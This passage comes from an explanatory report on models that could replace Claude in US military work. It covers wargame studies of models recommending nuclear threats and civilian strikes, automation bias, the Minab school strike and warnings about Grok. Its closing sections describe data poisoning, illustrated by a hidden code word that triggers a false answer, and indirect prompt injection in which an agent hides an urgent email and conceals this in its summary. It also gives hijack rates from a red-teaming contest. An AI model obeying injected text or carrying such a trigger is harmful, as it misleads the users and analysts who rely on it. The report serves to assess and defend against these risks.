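The researchers varied which nuclear-armed state the model was advising. In some versions, they added sentences that described the threat as existential and raised the option of a nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts across all the scenarios. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

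The table covers the escalation scenarios. "Mixed" is the share of prompts for which a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | Threat or use when advising the US | Same answer in all five runs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 36% | 20% |
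| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 8.2% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 1.9% | 9.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 9.8% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 12.1% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 1.0% | 12.6% | 31% | 34% |

Zhipu AI's Chinese model GLM recommended a nuclear option almost three times as often as Baidu's ERNIE, which is also Chinese. Nearly all of these recommendations were to threaten nuclear use, since no model recommended actual use more than 2% of the time.

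The share of nuclear answers also depended heavily on which state the model advised. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. For an American user, the gap between Claude and two of the model families that replaced it at the Pentagon was under two percentage points. The benchmark did not include Grok. Moving from Claude to GLM would add about four points for the United States but 18 for Pakistan, so a small ally or a foreign government can't assume that results for American users apply to it.

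A higher rate is not necessarily a fault. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser who knew its policy might well recommend threats more often. Jensen and colleagues collected no expert answers for comparison, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking for buyers.

The order of the models also changed with the subject. Claude was among the least likely to recommend nuclear options in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control in 54% of its answers, compared with 44% for GPT. Gemini was the most likely to recommend nuclear use and also the most likely to recommend avoiding escalation. Each of the eight models advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of its answers.

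### Inconsistency and error

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This figure measures inconsistency rather than error, since a model that recommended a nuclear strike every time would be perfectly consistent. Researchers can detect inconsistency by repeating a question, even when they don't know the right answer and so can't identify errors.

Inconsistency proves error only when a question has a single right answer. If a model is asked such a question five times and gives one answer three times and another twice, at least two of its answers are wrong. If both answers are defensible, there may be no error, but a commander would still want to know that the model could have given different advice.

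Five matching answers is a strict standard, so the 43% is not as bad as it sounds. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would meet that standard on only 44% of prompts. Even so, on a third of prompts, no answer came up more than three times in five.

An officer who asks a model once sees only one of the answers it might give. 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones, so asking again would often have exposed the problem. Asking again works less well with Gemini, which recommended nuclear use most often and was also the most consistent model, because repeated bad advice can look more trustworthy than advice from a model whose answers vary.

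Models can also give inconsistent recommendations when they answer in their own words instead of by multiple choice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested five older models this way and found that every one gave recommendations that differed in substance from run to run.

Some of the apparent effect of switching models may be ordinary variation between runs of the same model. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured both in a policy exercise where an AI judge rated the difficulty of 378 actions and a die roll settled whether each succeeded. When the judge could set the difficulty freely, running the same judge again changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about three percentage points more than that, a difference too small to confirm with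 nine games. When the judge could only adjust a figure from a rulebook, a second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. Judging a game differs from advising a commander, but a staff that wants more consistent answers may gain more from a fixed procedure than from a different model.

### Strikes on civilian targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied choices with a clearer right and wrong. He ran 90 simulations of an air war with three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1). In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, which included strikes on military sites such as airbases, "dual-use" sites such as power stations, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

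LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. LLaMA chose at least one such strike in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. With 30 simulations per model, the averages are imprecise, and only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant.

The models hardly differed on dual-use targets, averaging between 14.8 and 17.4 strikes. A strike on a dual-use target such as a power station is lawful in some circumstances, so a military lawyer would have to examine these recommendations most carefully. A lawyer could reject a strike on a refugee camp much more quickly. The models therefore differed most clearly in mistakes that people are relatively likely to catch.

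GPT-4o tied for first place on the multiple-choice test of military law in *ARMOR 2025*, yet it attacked civilian targets in a third of these simulations. A model can evidently recognise a rule in an exam and still break it when choosing actions. Drinkall also gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks. The average for the models' strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of the harm.

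Half of the 30 available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. Drinkall also didn't test human players, so the results don't show whether officers given the same list would have done better.

### Nuclear crises with an opponent

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

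| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Claude used tactical weapons in 12 of those and GPT-5.2 in nine, a gap that chance could easily produce. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Its two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

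GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, a difference far larger than chance can explain. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Still, a buyer who had tested the three models only in open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was by far the most restrained.

GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model because its restraint showed opponents that they could escalate safely, but it won 75% of its games with deadlines. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. Concessions can help end real crises, as President Kennedy's secret promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey did in the Cuban missile crisis, so an adviser that never suggests them would be a poor one.

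The game's rules may explain part of this. Whichever side took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Real crises often don't reward escalation.

Models behaved less severely in a classroom exercise that offered milder options. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American students who were given the same briefings and choices in four simulated crises, including disputes over Taiwan and Greenland. In the first round, Gemini and Claude made the same choice as the students just over half the time, ChatGPT 46% of the time and Grok 25%. In the second round, no model matched the students on more than a third of choices. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so a model that escalates as a crisis develops is not necessarily behaving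 differently from people. The students were not experienced commanders, and disagreeing with them is not an error, but Grok's low rate of agreement suggests that a user who switched to it would notice a change in the advice.

### Are more capable models more restrained?

Some older results suggest that weaker models escalate more. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI in which the small Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If this were generally true, a user who had to settle for a weaker model would get more aggressive advice as well as more mistakes.

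The newer results don't support the idea that weaker models recommend nuclear options more often. ERNIE 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, two of the weaker models that Jensen and colleagues tested, recommended them least often. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much more capable, did so more often.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared three sizes of Claude with models from other developers. Each model advised a fictional country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians and said the country's leaders expected to win. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which each model recommended a launch.

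| Model | Country is losing | Sides are level | Country is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus is the most capable of the three Claude models and Haiku the least. Haiku launched least often when the country was losing, and Opus launched least often in the other two situations. Sonnet, which is between them in capability, launched most often in all three.

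Training may affect escalation more than capability does. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier wargame in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It had much of the same underlying ability as the ordinary GPT-4, but it was the only one of the five that had not been trained on human feedback, which makes a model's answers more acceptable to people.

A model's behavior in a simulated crisis can depend heavily on the design of the test. GPT-5.2 was in all three nuclear studies. It almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, used tactical weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, and launched in every English-language run of Touchent's study. A developer that wants to show its model is the more restrained choice would have to test it in situations like the buyer's, because general ability and rank in one simulation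 are not enough evidence.

### What users can change

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature because users can reduce escalation themselves. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48%. Telling the model to write private notes on de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in ten simulations. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

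If the de-escalation instruction worked equally well on GLM, its share of nuclear recommendations in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues would fall from 23% to about 10%, about the same as Claude's. Some of the harm added by a more aggressive substitute would then be avoidable, which would weaken the case for supplying the frontier model. But a user could give Claude the same instruction, and nobody knows which model would change more.

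Touchent's experiments show that changing the prompt's language can widen the gap between models' launch rates. When the two sides were evenly matched, switching the prompt to Japanese reduced Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 93% to 17%, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek still launched at least 93% of the time. The Japanese prompts had a clear effect only on models that sometimes chose not to launch in English, so they helped least with the models most prone to launching.

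Small changes to a prompt can also make a model's advice more aggressive by accident. When Touchent told Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the sentences about an existential threat and a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models. An officer who writes an alarmed prompt may get more aggressive advice from some models than from others.

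Elbaum and Panter tested one small model, ran ten simulations for each change, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. They also acknowledge that escalation is sometimes the right choice. An instruction that always favours restraint could produce the kind of adviser that lost Payne's open-ended games.

### From a simulation to a headquarters

These studies support the claims that models can differ in their advice on the use of force, and that a buyer should test a replacement before relying on it in a crisis. They are also a reason to expect F and S in the break-even formula to differ for this kind of work. They don't show which is larger, because nobody has established how much harm each recommendation would cause or prevent.

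Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton, says it is uncertain how far the major powers use AI in real military decisions, as opposed to wargames (quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*).

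In Payne's and Drinkall's games, a model's choice took effect at once. In a headquarters it would be one input among many, and officers could reject it, ask for more intelligence, consult an ally or ask for an option that was not on the list. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the subjects, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve.

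A model's tendencies may have as much effect in a real crisis as in a game, even though people can reject its advice. An analyst is more likely to ask what an enemy's troop movements mean than whether to launch a missile. If one model tends to describe such movements as preparations for an attack and another as an exercise, the choice of model could influence the commander even if neither model recommends anything. None of these simulations measured that influence. To measure it, researchers would have to give similar staffs the same crisis but different models, then compare the plans that reach the commander.

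## How model errors reach human decisions

A model's wrong answer does harm only when somebody acts on it. Several people may see the answer before that, and any of them could notice the mistake. The estimate of harm includes the share of errors they miss, which can differ between two models even if the staff stay the same.

### From output to decision

Suppose a model summarizes an intelligence report and changes "the convoy may be carrying missiles" to "the convoy is carrying missiles." The analyst who asked for the summary could catch the error by opening the original report. The summary then goes to a targeting specialist, a lawyer, and finally the commander. If, hypothetically, the analyst catches 60 of every 100 such errors, the specialist catches 20 of the remaining 40, and the lawyer catches 5 of the remaining 20, then 15 reach the commander.

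That calculation assumes each person examines the evidence independently. A lawyer who reads only the summary can judge whether a strike on a missile convoy would be lawful, but can't tell that nobody has confirmed the convoy is carrying missiles. If the specialist and the lawyer both rely on the summary, all 40 errors that the analyst missed reach the commander, who may feel reassured that three people have looked at each one.

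Checking targets also takes time and people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched an Iraq war targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff with only 20 people. If it takes half an hour to compare one target with recent imagery, 20 people working 12-hour shifts need just over two days to check 1,000 targets. A headquarters that wants to strike them all on the first day has to add staff or check less.

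People can also reject a correct output, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, overriding the ship's Aegis combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The opposite tendency, automation bias, is to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

### How often people follow wrong advice

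Researchers measure automation bias by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Horowitz and Kahn did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

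After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. In the instructions, the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human analyst and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They decided at random whether it was right. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most.

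In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey of similar age who had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey participants. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the survey participants 18.2%.

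Cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, little better than guessing between two options, which gave them a good reason to take advice. Cadets still resisted bad advice more than the public after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the researchers can't say whether military training caused the difference.

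The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading as evidence that aversion is a much bigger problem than bias. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is roughly how many easy trials would have included AI advice. The results therefore seem to include trials in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

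Analysts will often resist bad advice less well than the cadets did, a standard at which they would catch over 90% of a model's errors. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, but an analyst who asks a model to summarise 200 reports has no answer of their own to compare with the summary. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice omissions, which made up six in ten of the failures in the mission-analysis test of newer models. The cadets' adviser only named a side, whereas a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

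### When a human check makes results worse

On average, a person and an AI model working together do worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. If performance follows a bell curve, the average combination scores below about 59% of the results from the better one alone.

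Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are worse at a task than the AI can't tell which of its answers to change. Suppose a model gets five of 100 answers wrong. If reviewers correct three of those errors but also change seven right answers to wrong ones, the number of errors rises to nine.

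This is not a reason to take people out of targeting. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with the better of the two working alone, so a combination that does worse than the AI may still do better than the people. Errors also differ in severity. Reviewers who make seven supply forecasts worse but stop one strike on a hospital have prevented many deaths, even though they made the results less accurate overall.

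The finding suggests that tests of models on their own can exaggerate how much a frontier model and its substitute would differ in use. Staff corrections should improve the output of a substitute that is worse than the staff at a task, but may worsen the output of a frontier model that is better than the staff.

### When a better model lets more errors through

A stronger model makes fewer errors than a weaker one, but those errors may be harder to spot, and its users may relax, whereas users of the weaker model may learn to check it carefully. This table uses invented numbers to show how these effects can offset each other over 1,000 reports.

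| | Weaker model | Stronger model, less checking | Stronger model, same checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 8 | 16 |
| Errors uncaught | 10 (1%) | 12 (1.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |

With less checking, more of the stronger model's errors than the weaker model's get past users, even though the stronger model makes less than half as many. The numbers are equal if users catch half of the stronger model's errors. More generally, if the weaker model makes 2.5 times as many errors, users can miss up to 2.5 times as large a share of the stronger model's errors before its advantage disappears.

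The closer two models are in accuracy, the smaller the lapse in checking that would make the more accurate one more harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 intelligence reports, the frontier model misread 2%, the substitute misread 2.8%, and staff caught 90% of each model's errors. If staff caught only 85% of the frontier model's errors but still 90% of the substitute's, three of the frontier model's errors would reach a decision, compared with 2.8 of the substitute's. For a user choosing among the leading models, the staff's checking may matter more than the model's accuracy. But if a small local model makes four times as many errors as a frontier model, users would have to check the frontier model's work very carelessly before the small model was safer.

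The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still undergoing testing. If analysts were equally wary of a less tested model, it could make almost twice as many errors without the analysts accepting more of them. But the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions, so people won't always be this cautious. People who distrust a model will also reject some of its correct advice.

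Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. This supports the idea that a reliable model makes its users less careful. But an aid of varying accuracy differs from one that is consistently mediocre, so the review doesn't show how much less people would check a model with a 2% error rate than one with a 5% error rate.

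An agency could compare the two models by randomly assigning similar analysts to each and counting the errors that reach a decision. This would be slow with real errors, because reliably distinguishing a rate of 1% from 1.2% would take about 43,000 reports per model. Planting known errors in the output and recording who catches them would be much quicker. About 200 planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a 40% catch rate from the 50% at which the two models would do equally well.

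The planted errors would have to resemble those each model makes, and be rare enough that analysts don't become unusually suspicious. The agency would also have to count the correct answers that analysts change to wrong ones, and repeat the trial after several months, when the analysts may have become less vigilant.

If the trial showed that people check the stronger model too little, the agency could change its procedures instead of the model. In the research that Kahn and colleagues review, the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For example, an analyst might have to open two of the original reports before approving a summary. Procedures can also make matters worse. If a headquarters orders its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, even staff with no automation bias will pass on the system's errors.

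### Trust carried over to a new model

Kahn worried that after the Pentagon's switch, staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. That habit could cause harm even if the two models were equally accurate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models have a 2% error rate. The analyst catches 80% of the familiar model's errors, so four in 1,000 reports go forward with an uncaught error. If the analyst at first catches only half of the new model's errors, ten in 1,000 do. The models would score the same on an accuracy test, but the harm from errors would be two and a half times as high with the new model until the analyst learned its faults.

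The switch could also make people more careful. Staff who resent losing a familiar tool may distrust its replacement's answers. The cadets' response to the words "still undergoing testing" suggests that telling users frankly how much testing a new model has had could make some of them more cautious.

In the aircraft experiment, the researchers decided at random which recommendations were wrong, so an adviser's description had nothing to do with its accuracy. The cadets still deferred more to the adviser described as extensively tested. When the Pentagon approves a replacement model for its classified networks, staff may treat the approval as a reason to trust the model before anyone in the office has seen how it fails. The experiment can't show how long such trust lasts, because the typical cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes.

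### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. As of June, the US had not officially admitted causing the deaths, but said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

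News reports largely agree that the mistake began with outdated intelligence. US military records still listed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials ignored alerts built into the target-development software to re-verify old intelligence.

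Later reviews could have caught the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

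Accounts conflict on AI's role in the strike. In The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, officials said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. People involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. In October Bloomberg reported that the unpublished inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which is fiercely critical of the administration.

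These accounts may be compatible, because software can pass on a false database entry without making an error of its own, and staff can still trust the result too much. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, including some that help it flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Officials maintain that Maven doesn't select targets itself and say it can't correct the military's authoritative databases.

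Claude's part is even less clear, because it was only one component of Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets and works with other software to identify points of interest. KEYT reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. On 23 October, EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had still not published its findings or announced a release date.

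The role of AI in the strike, including Claude's, is therefore unknown. The strike isn't evidence that Claude was dangerous, or that a substitute would have been safer or worse. To compare them, investigators would have to establish which part of the system put the school on the list and whether a different model would have flagged the same outdated record.

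## How well the substitutes are tested and secured

A model that is as accurate as Claude can still be a worse substitute if an enemy can manipulate it more easily, or if nobody has looked for its weaknesses. US officials have raised such concerns about two possible replacements: xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon now uses, and DeepSeek, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. The Pentagon did not adopt DeepSeek, so its faults matter mainly to other users, such as contractors, utilities and foreign militaries.

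### Warnings about Grok

In late February 2026, while the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were failing, Axios reported that the Pentagon had reached a deal with xAI to use Grok on classified systems. xAI had accepted the "any lawful use" terms. Four days later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) described warnings from several parts of the government.

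The best documented safety concerns about Grok came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. A GSA team wrote that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means doing something harmful because a user asked for it, the opposite of a wrongful refusal. The finding is limited to unguarded configurations, but a buyer can put filters and instructions around a model, and a military version presumably has some. The newspaper quoted the report itself, but relied on unnamed people for the claims that the team had sent it to top GSA officials and that safety concerns were a large part of why GSA had kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try out different models.

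GSA was also offering Grok to federal agencies, under an agreement announced in September 2025, for 42 cents per agency, which GSA (2025) called its lowest price for such a product. GSA official Josh Gruenbaum told the newspaper that the agency evaluates frontier models rigorously, had followed its procedures with xAI, and stood by its decision to keep offering Grok. The agency's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had told FedScoop about a new safety team and a method for red-teaming models, or attacking them to find weaknesses.

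Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that in November 2024 the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, and that this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The agency's review is classified, so everything public about its warning comes from these sources, who did not say publicly what the concerns were. The review was 15 months old when news of the classified deal appeared, and xAI had released Grok 3 and Grok 4 in the meantime.

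Unnamed sources also described memos by the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff, who questioned whether Grok met government standards and sent their concerns up the chain of command. The head of that staff, Matthew Johnson, left in mid-February, and the sources said this was partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. When the newspaper contacted Johnson, he pointed to a farewell post praising his team. The newspaper also reported that under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok because its guardrails were weak, its training data was hard to trace and xAI had done too little red-teaming.

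The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok, but his published statement did not address the individual warnings. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper, though they had answered related criticism elsewhere. After Grok praised Hitler in 2025, Musk conceded that Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts". When Grok later produced sexualised images of women and children, xAI said it had added safeguards, and Musk said the company fixed such bugs immediately. Branch replies in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that independent tests still found problems on Grok's own website and app. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and much of his evidence concerns image generation by the public product, which an intelligence analyst might never use.

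The warnings deserve some weight because they came from different offices over more than a year. But most of them came from one newspaper's sources, some of whom may have opposed the department's wider push to adopt AI quickly. Officials also found that Grok's behaviour made it good at playing the adversary in wargames, according to people familiar with the discussions. Grok does refuse some requests, and on the benchmark of soldiers' questions, Grok 4 refused as often as Claude 4.5 Opus.

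### Data poisoning

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests had found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.

A hostile intelligence service could publish a few hundred web pages that pair an invented code word with the false claim that a certain radar is used only for weather forecasting. If a developer trained a model on those pages along with billions of others, the model might answer most questions about the radar correctly and pass its tests, but give the false answer whenever a report contains the code word. Researchers have found that 250 malicious documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, regardless of the model's size.

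The main defence against harmful training data is to know where the data came from and check it, which makes the earlier complaint about tracing Grok's data relevant. Keeping the model on a classified network doesn't help, because the damage happens before the model gets there.

The claim about Grok's susceptibility is hard to assess because the sources gave no figures and did not identify the version. A proper test would involve training copies of several models on poisoned data, which outsiders can't usually do with a commercial model. The reviewers may instead have given finished models false documents and counted how often each one repeated the falsehoods. A tendency to repeat them would also be a serious weakness in an intelligence tool, but users could reduce the risk by controlling which documents the model reads.

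Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter on 15 March what protected Grok against data poisoning and whether the department had done any of its usual testing and evaluation. She also cited a BBC report that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google searches. That leak involved the public service, but it was a reason to ask how xAI would handle military data.

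### How an attacker hijacks an agent

Unlike data poisoning, which happens before a model is in use, agent hijacking happens while an agent is working, and the attacker only needs to place text where the agent will read it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to check for urgent emails. An attacker has already sent the user a message that looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the agent opens the inbox, the model receives the attacker's words as text, just as it received the user's request. If the model treats them as a command, it hides the urgent email and writes a normal-looking summary of the rest, so the user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

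Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to prompt injection because their adversaries wrote much of what they read. An adversary who suspects that an American AI agent will process its intercepted messages could add a line telling the agent to leave a particular brigade out of its report. Isolating the network would not stop this attack, because the agency itself would bring the message in.

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often such attacks work by holding a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, supported the contest. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed it. Participants hijacked every model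 at least once, but success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.5 and about eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Claude models were the hardest to hijack, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. Grok 4 is newer than the version the NSA reviewed, and it did better than the warnings might suggest, although the contest did not test for data poisoning or unsafe compliance. A Google model did worst in the contest. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work.

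The replayed attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on Google's next version, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time. Some of that improvement may come from the choice of attacks, since the set included some that had already beaten the older model and none developed against the newer one. But the difference is large enough that buyers need to know exactly which version they are getting. xAI has also released newer models since Grok 4, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

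These rates overstate the danger of any single attack outside the contest. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the study, but nobody from Google or xAI did. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants could not deliberately concentrate their attacks on a rival's product.

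Capability was a poor predictor of security. More capable models were hijacked slightly less often, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore recommends comparative security tests so that users can learn the risks of models they might adopt.

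Attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but no attack that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 model worked on Opus. An adversary that had spent months preparing attacks on Claude could therefore reuse much of that work if its target switched to another model.

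### DeepSeek's vulnerability

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on US frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

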